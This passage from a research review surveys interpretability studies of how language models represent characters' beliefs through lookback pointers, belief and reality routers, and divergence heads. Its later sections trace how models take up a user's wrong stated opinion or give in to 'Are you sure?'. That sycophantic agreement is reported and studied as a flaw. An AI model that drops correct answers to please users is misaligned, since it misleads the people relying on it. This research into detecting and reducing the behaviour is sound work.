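All the tests so far edit the model by inserting something from another run. The last reply is to ablate the subspace in an ordinary run:

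h′ = h − RᵀRh.

Steele and colleagues removed a subspace in OLMo-2-7B that selects a character's belief over the true state of affairs. Accuracy on questions about the belief fell from 0.956 to 0.000, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed accuracy by less than 0.01. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace even when researchers aren't inserting activations.

Removal has to be thorough, because the same information may be readable along other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a probe, deleting its direction, and repeating with new probes until no linear probe beats chance. In nine of ten cases, removing the whole set of directions eliminated 78% to 98% of the model's performance above chance, compared with at most 3.9% for random sets. But in one case, removing 23 directions left a new probe close to chance on whether a quantity was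 odd or even and did not reduce the model's performance, so the model held that information without needing it there. As with ablation, a backup mechanism could also mask the effect of removing information the model does use.

Removing a component does not by itself show which variable it encodes. The strongest evidence combines removal with interchange interventions in which the hypothesis predicts a particular answer, such as "box", and the prediction also holds on new kinds of prompt.

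### What it is for a network to perform a computation

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar objection decades ago. They argued that if a system performs a computation whenever its states can be mapped onto the computation's states, then almost any physical object performs almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make that reply precise. On their account, which they call "no computation without abstraction", a network performs a computation only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, perhaps after a change of coordinates such as a rotation.

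They recognise that Sutter and colleagues' theorem revives the old objection in a stronger form, and are inclined to accept the consequence. A researcher can in principle use even a contrived mapping to control the network through the algorithm's variables, and for one fixed set of inputs they think an explanation needs to do little more. But researchers usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging "same" or "different" for each pair, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A mapping onto parts that the system itself uses gives a reason to expect this, but a contrived mapping does not.

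This defence keeps the definition simple, but if every mapping counts, a network that solves the marble story performs every algorithm that gives the right answers. Saying that it performs one of them then conveys almost nothing. A claim to have located a realiser therefore has to include the restrictions on the mapping, for example "this subspace holds Sally's belief, under a linear map that transfers to new stories".

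With that restriction, causal abstraction adds a good deal to Lewis's idea of a realiser. Like the detective's story about X, Y and Z, the algorithm defines "saw" and "belief" by their relations to each other and to the answer. The alignment then assigns part of the network to each role, and interchange interventions test all the assignments together. The realiser can be a subspace that shares its neurons with other realisers.

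Geiger, Harding and Icard require that a representation can be wrong, in addition to meeting the conditions of information and use. Editing "saw" to "yes" when Sally was away makes the network give the wrong answer, "box", which shows how part of a network could meet this requirement.

The approach also gives a principled way to decide when two realisers are relevantly different. Two models that represent Sally's belief in different layers but compute it by the same steps perform the same algorithm. If one model computes her belief while processing the story, and another stores "start", "end" and "saw" and combines them only when someone asks, they reach the same answers by different algorithms and so by different mechanisms.

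## How models track what a character believes

A model could work out Sally's belief while it processes the story, or store the facts and work out her belief only when asked about it. Most of the evidence favours the second. Much of it comes from three research groups, which used different stories and gave the parts they found different names ("pointer", "router" and "divergence signal"). Each group ran some of its experiments on a version of Qwen2.5-14B, which makes it easier to check whether the three names refer to the same thing.

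### Two drinks and a question

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of very plain stories called CausalToM. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains, because under the instructions characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or saw. Some versions add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which changes the correct answer about Bob to "coffee".

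The main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In an earlier draft, Prakash and colleagues report its accuracy as 95.7% on stories without the extra sentences and 99% on stories with them. They kept only stories the model answered questions about correctly and used 80 pairs for each intervention, so their results explain only its correct answers.

On this account, the model starts by giving each name, container and drink an ordering label, which records whether it is the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each "second". The label depends only on the order, so Carla would be "first" if she appeared before Bob.

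The model then uses the labels in an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It places one copy of a label, the address, at an earlier token beside some useful information, the payload. It places another copy, the pointer, at a later token where the model may need that information. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the two match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one.

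Answering the question about Carla's cup takes two lookbacks:

| Lookback | Pointer, at the last token | Address, at "coffee" | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Second character, second container | Second character, second container | The label "second drink" |
| Answer | Second drink | Second drink | The word "coffee" |

The binding lookback fetches a label, and the answer lookback uses that label to fetch the word that answers the question. The model processes the story before it reaches the question, so storing labelled information lets it prepare for many possible questions without answering any of them in advance.

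### Interventions on the two drinks

The best evidence for the pointer comes from an edit that makes the model give an answer that is wrong for both stories. The base story is the one above. In the source story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both prompts ask about Carla's cup, so the correct answer is "coffee" for the base story and "tea" for the source story. Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time.

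After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the last token holds the finished answer. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", because the source run's pointer refers to the first drink, which is beer in the base story. A copied answer could not have produced "beer", because that word does not appear in the source story.

To find the addresses, they used a source story with the same words but the two sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors at the same words in the source run. This swapped the drinks' addresses without moving the drinks themselves, and the model now answered "beer". The edit worked best in layers 33 to 38. In earlier layers the vectors mostly carry the drinks themselves, so the edit doesn't have the predicted effect.

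The labels start at the names and containers, where Prakash and colleagues found them in layers 20 to 34. To show this, they had to hold the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the edit changed the pointer and the address together, so the two still matched and the answer stayed "coffee".

A third lookback deals with visibility. When one character can observe the other, the model appears to attach a further label to the sentence that says so. The experimenters copied activations from a story in which one character could see the other's actions into a story in which she could not. If the edit worked, the model's answer would change from "unknown" to the name of a drink.

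| Activations copied | Layers where the edit worked |
|---|---|
| Those of the visibility sentence | 10 to 23 |
| Those of the question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, copying either set alone fails because it changes only the address or only the pointer. These failures are good evidence that a lookback takes place there. Prakash and colleagues think the lookback probably retrieves the ordering label of the character being observed, but stories with only two characters can't settle this.

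The CausalToM paper also studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and reports that the mechanism extends to BigToM, an older set of belief stories. In CausalToM, nobody changes a drink after pouring it, so each character's belief is either true or missing. The binding and answer lookbacks would work just as well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?", which isn't about belief. These stories therefore provide little evidence about how a model keeps a false belief separate from the truth.

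### A colour that is neither believed nor real

Steele and colleagues told models a character's false belief and the truth: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They used distributed alignment search to train a subspace at the value token, which holds the attributed colour, to control answers about Anna's belief.

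The same subspace controlled answers about reality almost as well. Transfer was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B, where 1 means the subspace had as much control as it did over the kind of question it was trained on. Random subspaces scored about 0.03. Transfer was also high, at 0.94, when the sentences were about materials instead of colours. Steele and colleagues call this subspace a value slot, which holds "blue" or "red" without marking the colour as believed or real.

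Even so, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a linear probe distinguished colour words in the clause about belief from those in the clause about reality with perfect accuracy. The activations at that position contain the distinction, but the subspace that controls the answer doesn't use it.

The model selects between the true and believed colours at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took a component of the activations from a separate text about another object in a third colour, such as one in which somebody believes a bowl is green. They inserted it into the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which models usually complete with the true colour. A component that carried a colour would have changed the answer to "green", but the answer changed every time to "blue", the colour the character believed the cup to be. This suggests that the component selects the believed value. A component taken from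 a statement of fact had the opposite effect. Steele and colleagues call these components routers.

Models have separate routers for belief and reality, and the two are nearly orthogonal. Using the wrong router produced at most 0.28 times the effect of using the right one, below the limit of 0.30 that Steele and colleagues had set before running the test on Mistral and OLMo-2.

The belief router is the subspace whose removal, described earlier, eliminated OLMo-2-7B's correct answers about belief. Removing the reality router cut the model's accuracy on reality from 1.000 to 0.022. Removing Qwen2.5-7B's routers cut its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.00 on belief and from 0.77 to 0.02 on reality. Removing random subspaces again made little difference, so both models seem to rely on their routers. In one control, inserting a belief component into a question already about belief should have changed nothing,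 but it sometimes disrupted Qwen's answer, perhaps because the inserted activations were slightly abnormal.

### How a value gets into the slot

A text can state what a character believes or leave the reader to infer it from what the character saw. In base models, a subspace trained on stated beliefs also largely controls inferred ones, and vice versa, so the model seems to store both kinds in the same place, although it forms them differently. When Steele and colleagues changed which of two painters the character had seen, the inferred belief changed in 98.5% to 99.5% of cases. Adding a sentence about visibility left a stated belief unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases.

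They suggest that the model uses a lookback to fill the slot when it has to infer the belief, but fills it directly when the text states the value. This is a sensible way to connect their results with those of Prakash and colleagues. But their evidence comes from changing the text, and they have not located the components that perform the inference.

Two asymmetries appeared only in Qwen. In Qwen2.5-14B, the belief router had 0.16 of the reality router's effect on questions about reality, while the reality router had 0.01 of the belief router's effect on questions about belief. Both figures were 0.01 or less in Mistral and in OLMo-2. The other asymmetry appeared after instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer from stated to inferred beliefs was 0.47, compared with 0.89 in the other direction. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct showed no such gap.

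The router asymmetry may arise partly because models treat reality as the default and belief as the special case. All the models tend to give the true colour when the question doesn't specify whether it is about reality or belief. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Mistral and OLMo-2 share that tendency and don't show the asymmetry. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the asymmetry was also too small to distinguish from variation between training runs of the search.

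Three models of about 3 billion parameters failed to infer a belief from what a character saw, while three of about 7 billion succeeded. Qwen2.5-3B had an accuracy of 87%, but its score differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter came last. With four worked examples in the prompt, it reached 87% regardless of order, so part of the apparent jump between model sizes comes from how researchers prompt the models. Worked examples didn't help the 3B model keep a stated belief apart from a conflicting fact, because it only learned a shortcut based on word order.

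### Paintings, hypotheticals and yesterday

Beliefs are not the only contexts in which a cup can have a colour other than its real one. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier treated beliefs, pictures, hypotheticals and past times as "mental spaces" that language builds by a single operation, whereas formal semantics gives them different logics. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested which arrangement models resemble. They trained a subspace to control the colour in one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and applied it unchanged to others, such as "Alice believes", "In the painting" and "Yesterday". They scored the result as

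transfer index = (effect on other contexts − random effect) / (effect on own context − random effect).

The index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The threshold for a shared mechanism, set in advance, was at least 0.7. Qwen and Falcon3 only just passed, and some of their individual runs fell below 0.7. Subspaces trained on sentences about the past also controlled sentences about the future, which were not in the training data.

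Within this shared subspace, contexts with similar meanings clustered, with fiction in one group and time in another. Belief was no further from hypotheticals than from any other context. Only subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well to other contexts.

These models are small enough to have trouble inferring a character's beliefs from what the character can see. The sentences here state every colour, which makes the task easier, but the evidence for a shared router still comes from weaker models than the evidence for separate belief and reality routers. The two findings are compatible if models use one mechanism for beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals and a different one for reality. It is still unclear whether the stricter test would also separate a belief router from a painting router.

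Nested contexts use the same slot but different routers. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the subspace for the past belief controlled the present belief at 0.90 of its own range, but neither context's router affected answers about the other context. Larger models, most of them instruction-tuned, gave similar results for a photograph of a painting and for a painting that somebody has a belief about.

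In the same paper, Steele and colleagues gave models a sorting rule under which blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object. Another always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace for reporting also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. This matters for any trait defined by its effects, because a subspace that controls what a model says about a character's belief might not control what the model predicts that character will do.

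### Outdated beliefs, photographs and lists

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) asked models what a character would do. In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model is asked where Alice would go to find the truck. The correct answer is Elm Avenue if she missed the move and Juniper Lane if she saw it.

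Two comparison tasks involve nobody's beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is what the picture shows. In the other, a short Python program makes a list called `a` and then defines `b` from it. With `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes, but with `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

In many brain-imaging studies that use the photograph task, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many researchers have taken this as evidence that people have brain mechanisms dedicated to thinking about minds.

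Sahin and colleagues patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. They had to separate heads that register an outdated belief from heads that simply carry the answer. To do this, they used pairs of prompts with the same answer:

- In the source, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses it. She would go to Elm Avenue.
- In the target, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and Alice sees it. She would go to Elm Avenue.

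If a head signals that the belief is outdated, copying its output from the source prompt to the target prompt should push the answer towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the target. Like "beer", Juniper Lane is not the correct answer to either prompt. Other pairs changed the answer but kept the belief's status the same, which identified the heads that retrieve the answer.

The divergence heads were mostly in layers 29 to 35 and the retrieval heads in layers 36 to 46. The two patterns of effects had a correlation of only 0.21. When the belief's status and the answer changed together, the sum of the two patterns had a correlation of 0.98 with the heads' effects, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for each pattern alone.

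Mostly the same divergence heads mattered in all three tasks. The correlation was 0.90 between the belief and code tasks, 0.85 between the photograph and code tasks, and 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks. The belief task was oddly closer to the one with Python lists than to the one with photographs, which counts against the idea that the heads respond to features of stories.

### Uneven transfer between the tasks

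Two tasks can use the same heads in different ways. Sahin and colleagues estimated a steering direction for each of 22 divergence heads from one task and applied it in another. The table gives the effect as a percentage of what the second task's own direction achieved, with random directions as the baseline.

| Direction from | On belief prompts | On photograph prompts | On code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
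| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Every direction worked better than chance, so the tasks share something. But a direction from code had less than a quarter of the normal effect on photographs. Transfer to belief prompts was strongest, perhaps partly because the researchers had chosen the 22 heads for their effects on beliefs. They also estimated and tested each task's own direction on the same prompts, which slightly inflates the 100% figures.

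The divergence signal seems to work partly by changing where the retrieval heads attend. On false-belief prompts, these heads normally attend more to the old location than to the new one. Subtracting a "false belief minus true belief" direction just before the heads reversed this, and adding it to true-belief prompts had the opposite effect. Restoring the heads' original queries undid 21% of the shift in the model's preference on false-belief prompts and 58% on true-belief prompts. Much of the signal's influence therefore does not pass through these queries.

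The final answers changed less than the attention did. At the chosen strength, the model's answer switched to the other location on 31% of true-belief prompts but only 5% of false-belief prompts. Other information at the last token was usually enough to preserve the original answer.

The story results could also be explained by position. In every story, an outdated belief points to the first location mentioned, so a signal meaning "choose the first place" would look the same as one meaning "this belief is outdated". Experimenters can vary the two separately in the code task. There, the divergence heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.85 with whether the list was a copy and at most 0.21 with position. Patching these heads also had nearly the same effect when the answer's position was identical in both prompts.

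In a further test, the heads distinguished a copied list from a shared one even when the question was about an item that had never changed. This suggests that "divergence" is a loose name for what they track. They may detect that b is a separate record, even when b is correct about the item in question. In Alice's case, this would be closer to "Alice is relying on older information" than to "Alice is mistaken". Position mattered more in this test than in the earlier one, so the heads probably also carry some information about position.

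Sahin and colleagues replicated some of these results in Gemma-2-27B-it. Gemma's divergence heads for beliefs overlapped with those for photographs, its retrieval heads were in later layers, and the effects added up in the same way. The outputs of its divergence heads also distinguished copied lists from shared ones. They ran the steering and attention experiments only in Qwen.

### No running record of the world

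A character's beliefs are one of many things that can change during a text. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler example, the contents of seven numbered boxes, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* The text lists what is in each box, then describes objects being added, removed and moved, and ends with a question about one box.

CodeLlama-13B doesn't seem to keep an updated record of what every box contains as it reads. If it did, a probe at the end should be able to locate every object, but probes correctly located fewer than 30% of the objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were almost 90% accurate, where chance was about 50%. The model also seemed to gather the relevant sentences in parallel once it had identified that box, rather than work through the changes in order from layer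 to layer.

Adding an object to a box works much like binding a character to a drink. The model uses largely different attention heads early in the route for sentences that describe a box's first contents and for sentences that add to them, but some heads in the two sets do the same job and pass positional information through the same subspace. Different heads within one model can therefore fill even a role as simple as "binds this object to that box", depending on the kind of sentence.

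The model handles removal less well because it attaches a "removed" tag to the object without recording which box it came from, and the tag makes the object a less likely answer for every box. This causes no errors as long as each object exists only once and all the instructions make sense. Tang and colleagues correctly predicted that it would fail otherwise. When the hat was in Box 3 and the text said to remove the hat from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B omitted the hat from Box 3's contents 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. Cancelling the tag corrected 66% of these failures in CodeLlama-13B and 59% in Llama-3.1-70B.

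The tag could also cause errors in belief stories. If Anne takes the marble out of the basket while Sally is away, Sally still thinks it is there. A tag that suppresses "marble" everywhere would make the model more likely to give the wrong answer.

### When belief heads form in training

Some developers release copies of a model saved at many points during its training, which lets researchers see when a mechanism appears. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs interpretability experiments by itself. One of its projects used the saved copies of Pythia-1B. In one example, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the question is either where James thinks the final is or where it really is, which was New Jersey.

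One head in layer 4 mattered most for questions about James. Setting its output to zero reduced accuracy on these questions from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the factual questions was still 71%. Without three heads in later layers, accuracy on factual questions fell from 78% to 21%, and accuracy on questions about James rose to 100%. Neither change much harmed the model's general ability to predict text. The system found similar heads in Pythia-2.8B and in OLMo models.

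The ability to report James's belief was already strong after 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The ability to give the true answer in spite of James's belief developed later and more gradually. In both cases, ablating the relevant heads did more damage as the ability grew.

A model that always repeated the city in the prompt would get every question about James right and every factual question wrong. Pythia-1B behaved much like this without its three later heads. The layer-4 head might help the model copy, and the later heads might stop it from copying when the question is about the facts. The results therefore don't establish that models learn about other minds before they learn to hold on to facts. Researchers would need controls like the photographs and lists to show that the early head has anything to do with belief.

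These results are consistent with the threshold of 3 to 7 billion parameters, because here the text states what James believes, whereas the larger models had to infer a belief from what somebody saw.

### Pointer, router and divergence signal compared

The three signals all act at the end of the prompt, and all of them affect which value the model retrieves without containing that value. The experiments that revealed them changed different things:

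| Signal | What the experimenters varied | What the signal selects |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer in the answer lookback | The order in which the story introduces the drinks | One of two drinks |
| Router | Whether the inserted component came from a belief or a fact | The believed or the real value |
| Divergence signal | Whether the belief, photograph or list is out of date | The old or the current value |

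The pointer and the divergence signal are probably different. The pointer specifies a place in the order of the story, while the divergence heads' outputs in code depend much more on whether a list is a copy than on where the answer is. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal first determines whether the model should use the old value or the current one, and a lookback then finds the right token. They caution that with only two possible answers, a pointer is hard to distinguish from a simple bias towards one of the two locations. A story with three or more locations, or one in which Alice and Bob hold different outdated beliefs, would separate these possibilities.

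The router is harder to place. Steele and colleagues think it may belong to the pointer side of the lookback, but they edited the residual stream and did not test whether the router acts through the attention heads' queries.

The router and the divergence signal would differ in a story where Alice's belief is true, because a question about what she thinks still requires the belief router even though her belief matches reality. They would also differ when her belief is false but the question is about the truck's real location, because the model then needs the reality router despite the divergence in the story. An experiment that varied both the story and the question could test whether one signal depends on the question and the other on the story. It could use Qwen2.5-14B and also check whether the divergence heads write into the router's subspace.

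The most plausible combined account so far is that the model labels the characters, objects and values as it processes the story, and stores the labels beside the values. When the model reaches the question, signals at the end of the prompt determine whose version of events to use and whether it is the older or the newer one. Lookbacks then find the matching value, and later heads bring it to the output. No group has yet traced all of these steps in a single model on a single story.

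### Whether any part is specific to belief

The parts identified so far seem to be general-purpose. The model binds a drink to Carla with the same kind of labels it uses to bind an object to a box. The value slot holds real colours as well as believed ones, and the divergence heads also respond to photographs and lists. This is evidence against a dedicated belief mechanism at the stage where the model selects and retrieves its answer.

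These experiments reveal much less about earlier stages, because Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the last token. The model may already have inferred at earlier tokens that Alice missed the move. Each task requires a different inference there: what a person could see, when somebody took a photograph, or what a Python command does. Components that infer what a person could see could be specific to reasoning about minds, and patching only the last token would have missed them.

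The step from seeing to believing is also the least understood part of the other two accounts. Prakash and colleagues are unsure what the visibility lookback retrieves, and Steele and colleagues did not locate the components that infer a belief from what a character saw. If a model has any belief-specific mechanism, this step is the best place to look for it.

The simplicity of the stories limits all of these claims. CausalToM has four templates, Sahin and colleagues used three stories and one kind of program, and Steele and colleagues asked mostly about the colours of objects. Regular prompts let researchers line up activations and change one thing at a time, but they also allow shortcuts that would fail elsewhere. Sahin and colleagues cite an earlier study that generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move things, and selected those hardest for models. On those stories,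 GPT-4o's accuracy was 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's was 0%.

Those models are old, but Llama-3.1-70B is closely related to the model that answered the stories about Bob and Carla almost perfectly. The lookbacks that work for two characters and two drinks may fail in longer stories, or the model may use a different mechanism there. Sahin and colleagues also did not test repeated updates, as when a character sees an object move and then hears, wrongly, that it is back where it started.

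## How a user's stated opinion changes the answer

In the stories about Carla's cup and Alice's taco truck, the model had to answer with whatever the character believed. When a user asks a factual question and mentions a mistaken belief, that belief should not change the answer, but models often adopt it. Researchers call this sycophantic agreement when the model answers the question correctly on its own but gives the user's wrong answer once the user has stated it. Cases where the model was only guessing don't count, because it may then have good reason to follow the user's suggestion.

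*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of how this happens. (This is a different Chen from the one who probed for users' age and education.) The paper covers the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

### Three versions of one question

The questions had four options and covered science, medicine and engineering. In one of them, the right answer is helium and the user suggests hydrogen. Each question came in three versions:

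| Prompt | User's opinion | Helium's label | Hydrogen's label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | D | B | D |
| Opinion | "I believe the answer is (B)" | D | B | B |
| Label-swapped | None | B | D | B |

Stating the opinion and swapping the labels both change the model's answer from D to B. B is correct only after the swap, because it then stands for helium.

To find the cause of each change, Chen and colleagues patched activations at the last token from the plain run into the other two. Patching into the label-swapped run reveals the components that bring the chosen answer to the last token (answer retrieval). Patching into the opinion run reveals these and any components that bring the user's opinion there (opinion registration). A component that matters only in the opinion run therefore probably handles the opinion. The label-swapped run is needed for comparison because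 a head with a large effect on sycophancy might simply output answers.

They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, still answered correctly when the labels or the option texts were swapped, and answered incorrectly after at least one stated opinion. For Llama, 32.8% of the questions that met the other conditions also met the last one.

### The opinion reaches the last token first

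The logit lens can show when an answer is ready by converting the residual stream at an early layer into token scores as if that layer were the final one. In Llama, the probability of each of the four answer letters stayed near 25% up to layer 16. After that, the probability of the letter the model was about to give rose sharply, whether or not the user had stated an opinion.

The logit lens misses information that isn't yet in the form of an output token, so Chen and colleagues also patched the residual stream one layer at a time. Patching into the opinion run began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12, whereas patching into the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17. Something at the last token therefore favoured the user's answer about five layers before the model retrieved any answer. The order was the same in the other two models, Mistral (where retrieval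 begins after layer 17) and Gemma (after layer 27).

### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

Patching single heads showed the same division between early and late layers. From layer 17 onwards, a head's effect in the opinion run had a correlation of 0.85 with its effect in the label-swapped run, compared with only 0.26 in earlier layers. Some early heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had a large effect only when there was an opinion. Probes could decode the user's wrong answer from the outputs of these heads, but could not reliably decode the correct one. Probes on the later retrieval heads could decode whichever answer the model went on to give.

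Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found similar retrieval heads when they replaced the user's opinion with a persuasive passage. In a Llama 3 model, the most important head was also in layer 17, and it copied whichever option it attended to. Restoring only this head's attention pattern raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output. They also found such heads in Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models.

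The two teams describe the earlier steps differently. Sun and colleagues found heads that read the persuasive keywords and changed the vectors at the answer options, which made the wrong option attract more attention. Chen and colleagues followed a signal to the last token. Opinions and persuasive passages may work through different mechanisms, or each team may have found half of the same one because they patched different positions.

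In Llama, a few opinion heads account for most of the effect. The researchers selected only questions on which the unpatched model gave the user's answer. When they patched in the outputs of four opinion heads from the plain run, the model gave the user's answer on only 13.5% of these questions. The signal is more spread out in Mistral and Gemma, where patching ten heads reduced the rate to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

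Ablation gave similar results. Removing a single head raised accuracy on the opinion prompts by up to 44 percentage points in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Gemma, and lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by at most 6 points in any model. The choice of questions slightly exaggerates these gains, because accuracy started at 0% with an opinion and 100% without one, so any disturbance to the model could only raise the first figure and lower the second. This might explain a few points of improvement but is unlikely to explain a gain of 44.

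An opinion head could carry the answer itself, or only a reference to it, such as "the option the user named". To find out which, Chen and colleagues moved a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one. If the head carried the answer, the first question's wrong answer should have become more likely. Opinion heads had only about a fifth of the effect of retrieval heads, so they seem to carry mostly a reference that later heads use to look up the answer in the prompt. Such references resemble the pointers in belief stories.

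### Other ways to state an opinion

Chen and colleagues repeated the search for early heads in Llama with other kinds of prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Correlation of the heads' effects | Shared among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| A trivia question with no options or letters | 0.85 | 8 |
| The user disagrees after the model's correct answer, and names another | 0.73 | 8 |
| The opinion describes the answer without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
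| The user only asks "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The trivia questions show that the heads don't depend on letters. The descriptions rule out simple copying. Instead of naming hydrogen, for example, the user refers to "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars".

These are good tests of whether the wording matters, but in all of them the opinion belongs to the user. A state that tracks the user's belief should also not respond to "My brother thinks it's hydrogen", and Chen and colleagues did not test this. The heads might carry any answer that the prompt proposes, in which case "opinion head" may be too narrow a name. Another of their experiments suggests this, because they again found early heads that carried the answer when they used the statement "The answer is (B)", with no speaker.

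### When the user only expresses doubt

A user who asks "Are you sure?" suggests no alternative, so a model that abandons its answer has to find another itself. Mostly different heads were responsible for this in both Llama and Mistral. Gemma changed its answer on only 0.8% of questions, which left 12 examples, too few to analyse.

When the user expressed doubt, certain heads in Llama promoted a change of answer. Some of these heads had worked against the user's answer when the user named one. Probes could read the original correct answer from several of them after the user expressed doubt, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these pushback heads suppress that answer. This is plausible, because a head that lowers the score of "helium" needs information about which answer to lower. But the evidence is weaker than for the opinion heads, because it comes from patching and probes without a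 matching ablation test.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, had already studied this kind of doubt in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained probes on each head's output to distinguish conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept one. The most accurate probes came from a small number of heads, mainly in the middle layers. Steering those heads had these effects:

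| Correct answers abandoned | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Random directions | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions | 34.4% | 25.0% |

About a third of the improvement in Llama could therefore come from disturbing the heads in any direction. The heads attended mostly to the user's doubt and to the model's own apology, such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!" Their role is uncertain because a head that attends to the apology may be responding to a decision the model has already made. Genadi and colleagues had no equivalent of the label-swapped prompt to distinguish heads that respond to doubt from heads that output the new answer.

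### What training adds

The two behaviours also seem to appear at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have learned only to predict text, to the released assistants. They pointed out that the share of answers that change is a poor measure of influence, because it also depends on how firmly the model held its answer. They defined

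gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(claimed answer), and

push = gap before the claim − gap after it.

A user's claim can change a model's answer only if it shifts the scores toward the claimed answer by at least the original gap between the two answers. Suppose one model scores helium above hydrogen by 4 and another by 1, and the user's claim that the answer is hydrogen shifts the scores toward hydrogen by 2 in both. Only the second model changes its answer, although the claim influenced both equally.

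A claim in the prompt swayed every base model, and a professor's claim swayed them more than a claim from someone described as unreliable. When the prompt instead gave a bare objection after the model had answered, base models largely kept their answers. Every later version gave up more answers than its base model did, even when Yao and colleagues compared answers held equally firmly.

The heads fit the first of these results. Chen and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B shares seven of its ten strongest early heads and nine of its ten strongest retrieval heads with the assistant. Further training more than doubled the average effect of the assistant's ten strongest early heads, from 0.051 to 0.116, but barely changed the retrieval heads. They did not look for pushback heads in the base model. Training may have strengthened weak ones that already existed there, or it may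 have created a new mechanism.

### Heads that resist the user

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared prompts in which the user states a wrong answer with prompts in which the user states the right one. In twelve open models, many of the attention heads that differed most between the two also distinguish true from false statements when there is no user to agree with. Setting these shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but the model's accuracy at judging facts hardly changed (69% to 70%).

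This is consistent with the results for opinion heads, because the two prompt comparisons find different components. Comparing prompts with and without an opinion finds components that carry the opinion, while comparing wrong opinions with right ones finds components that register the mistake. A model could agree with a user because the first set has a strong effect or because the second has a weak one, and its answer would look the same either way.

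Genadi and colleagues found a smaller overlap with truthfulness, with about a third of the most important heads for abandoning an answer also among the most important for truthfulness. However, they studied cases where the user expresses doubt without proposing an answer for the model to judge. Pandey also tested contested questions with no factual answer. Many of the same heads mattered, but they wrote along a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual errors, so two behaviours can share heads without sharing a representation.

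### Agreement, praise and matters of opinion

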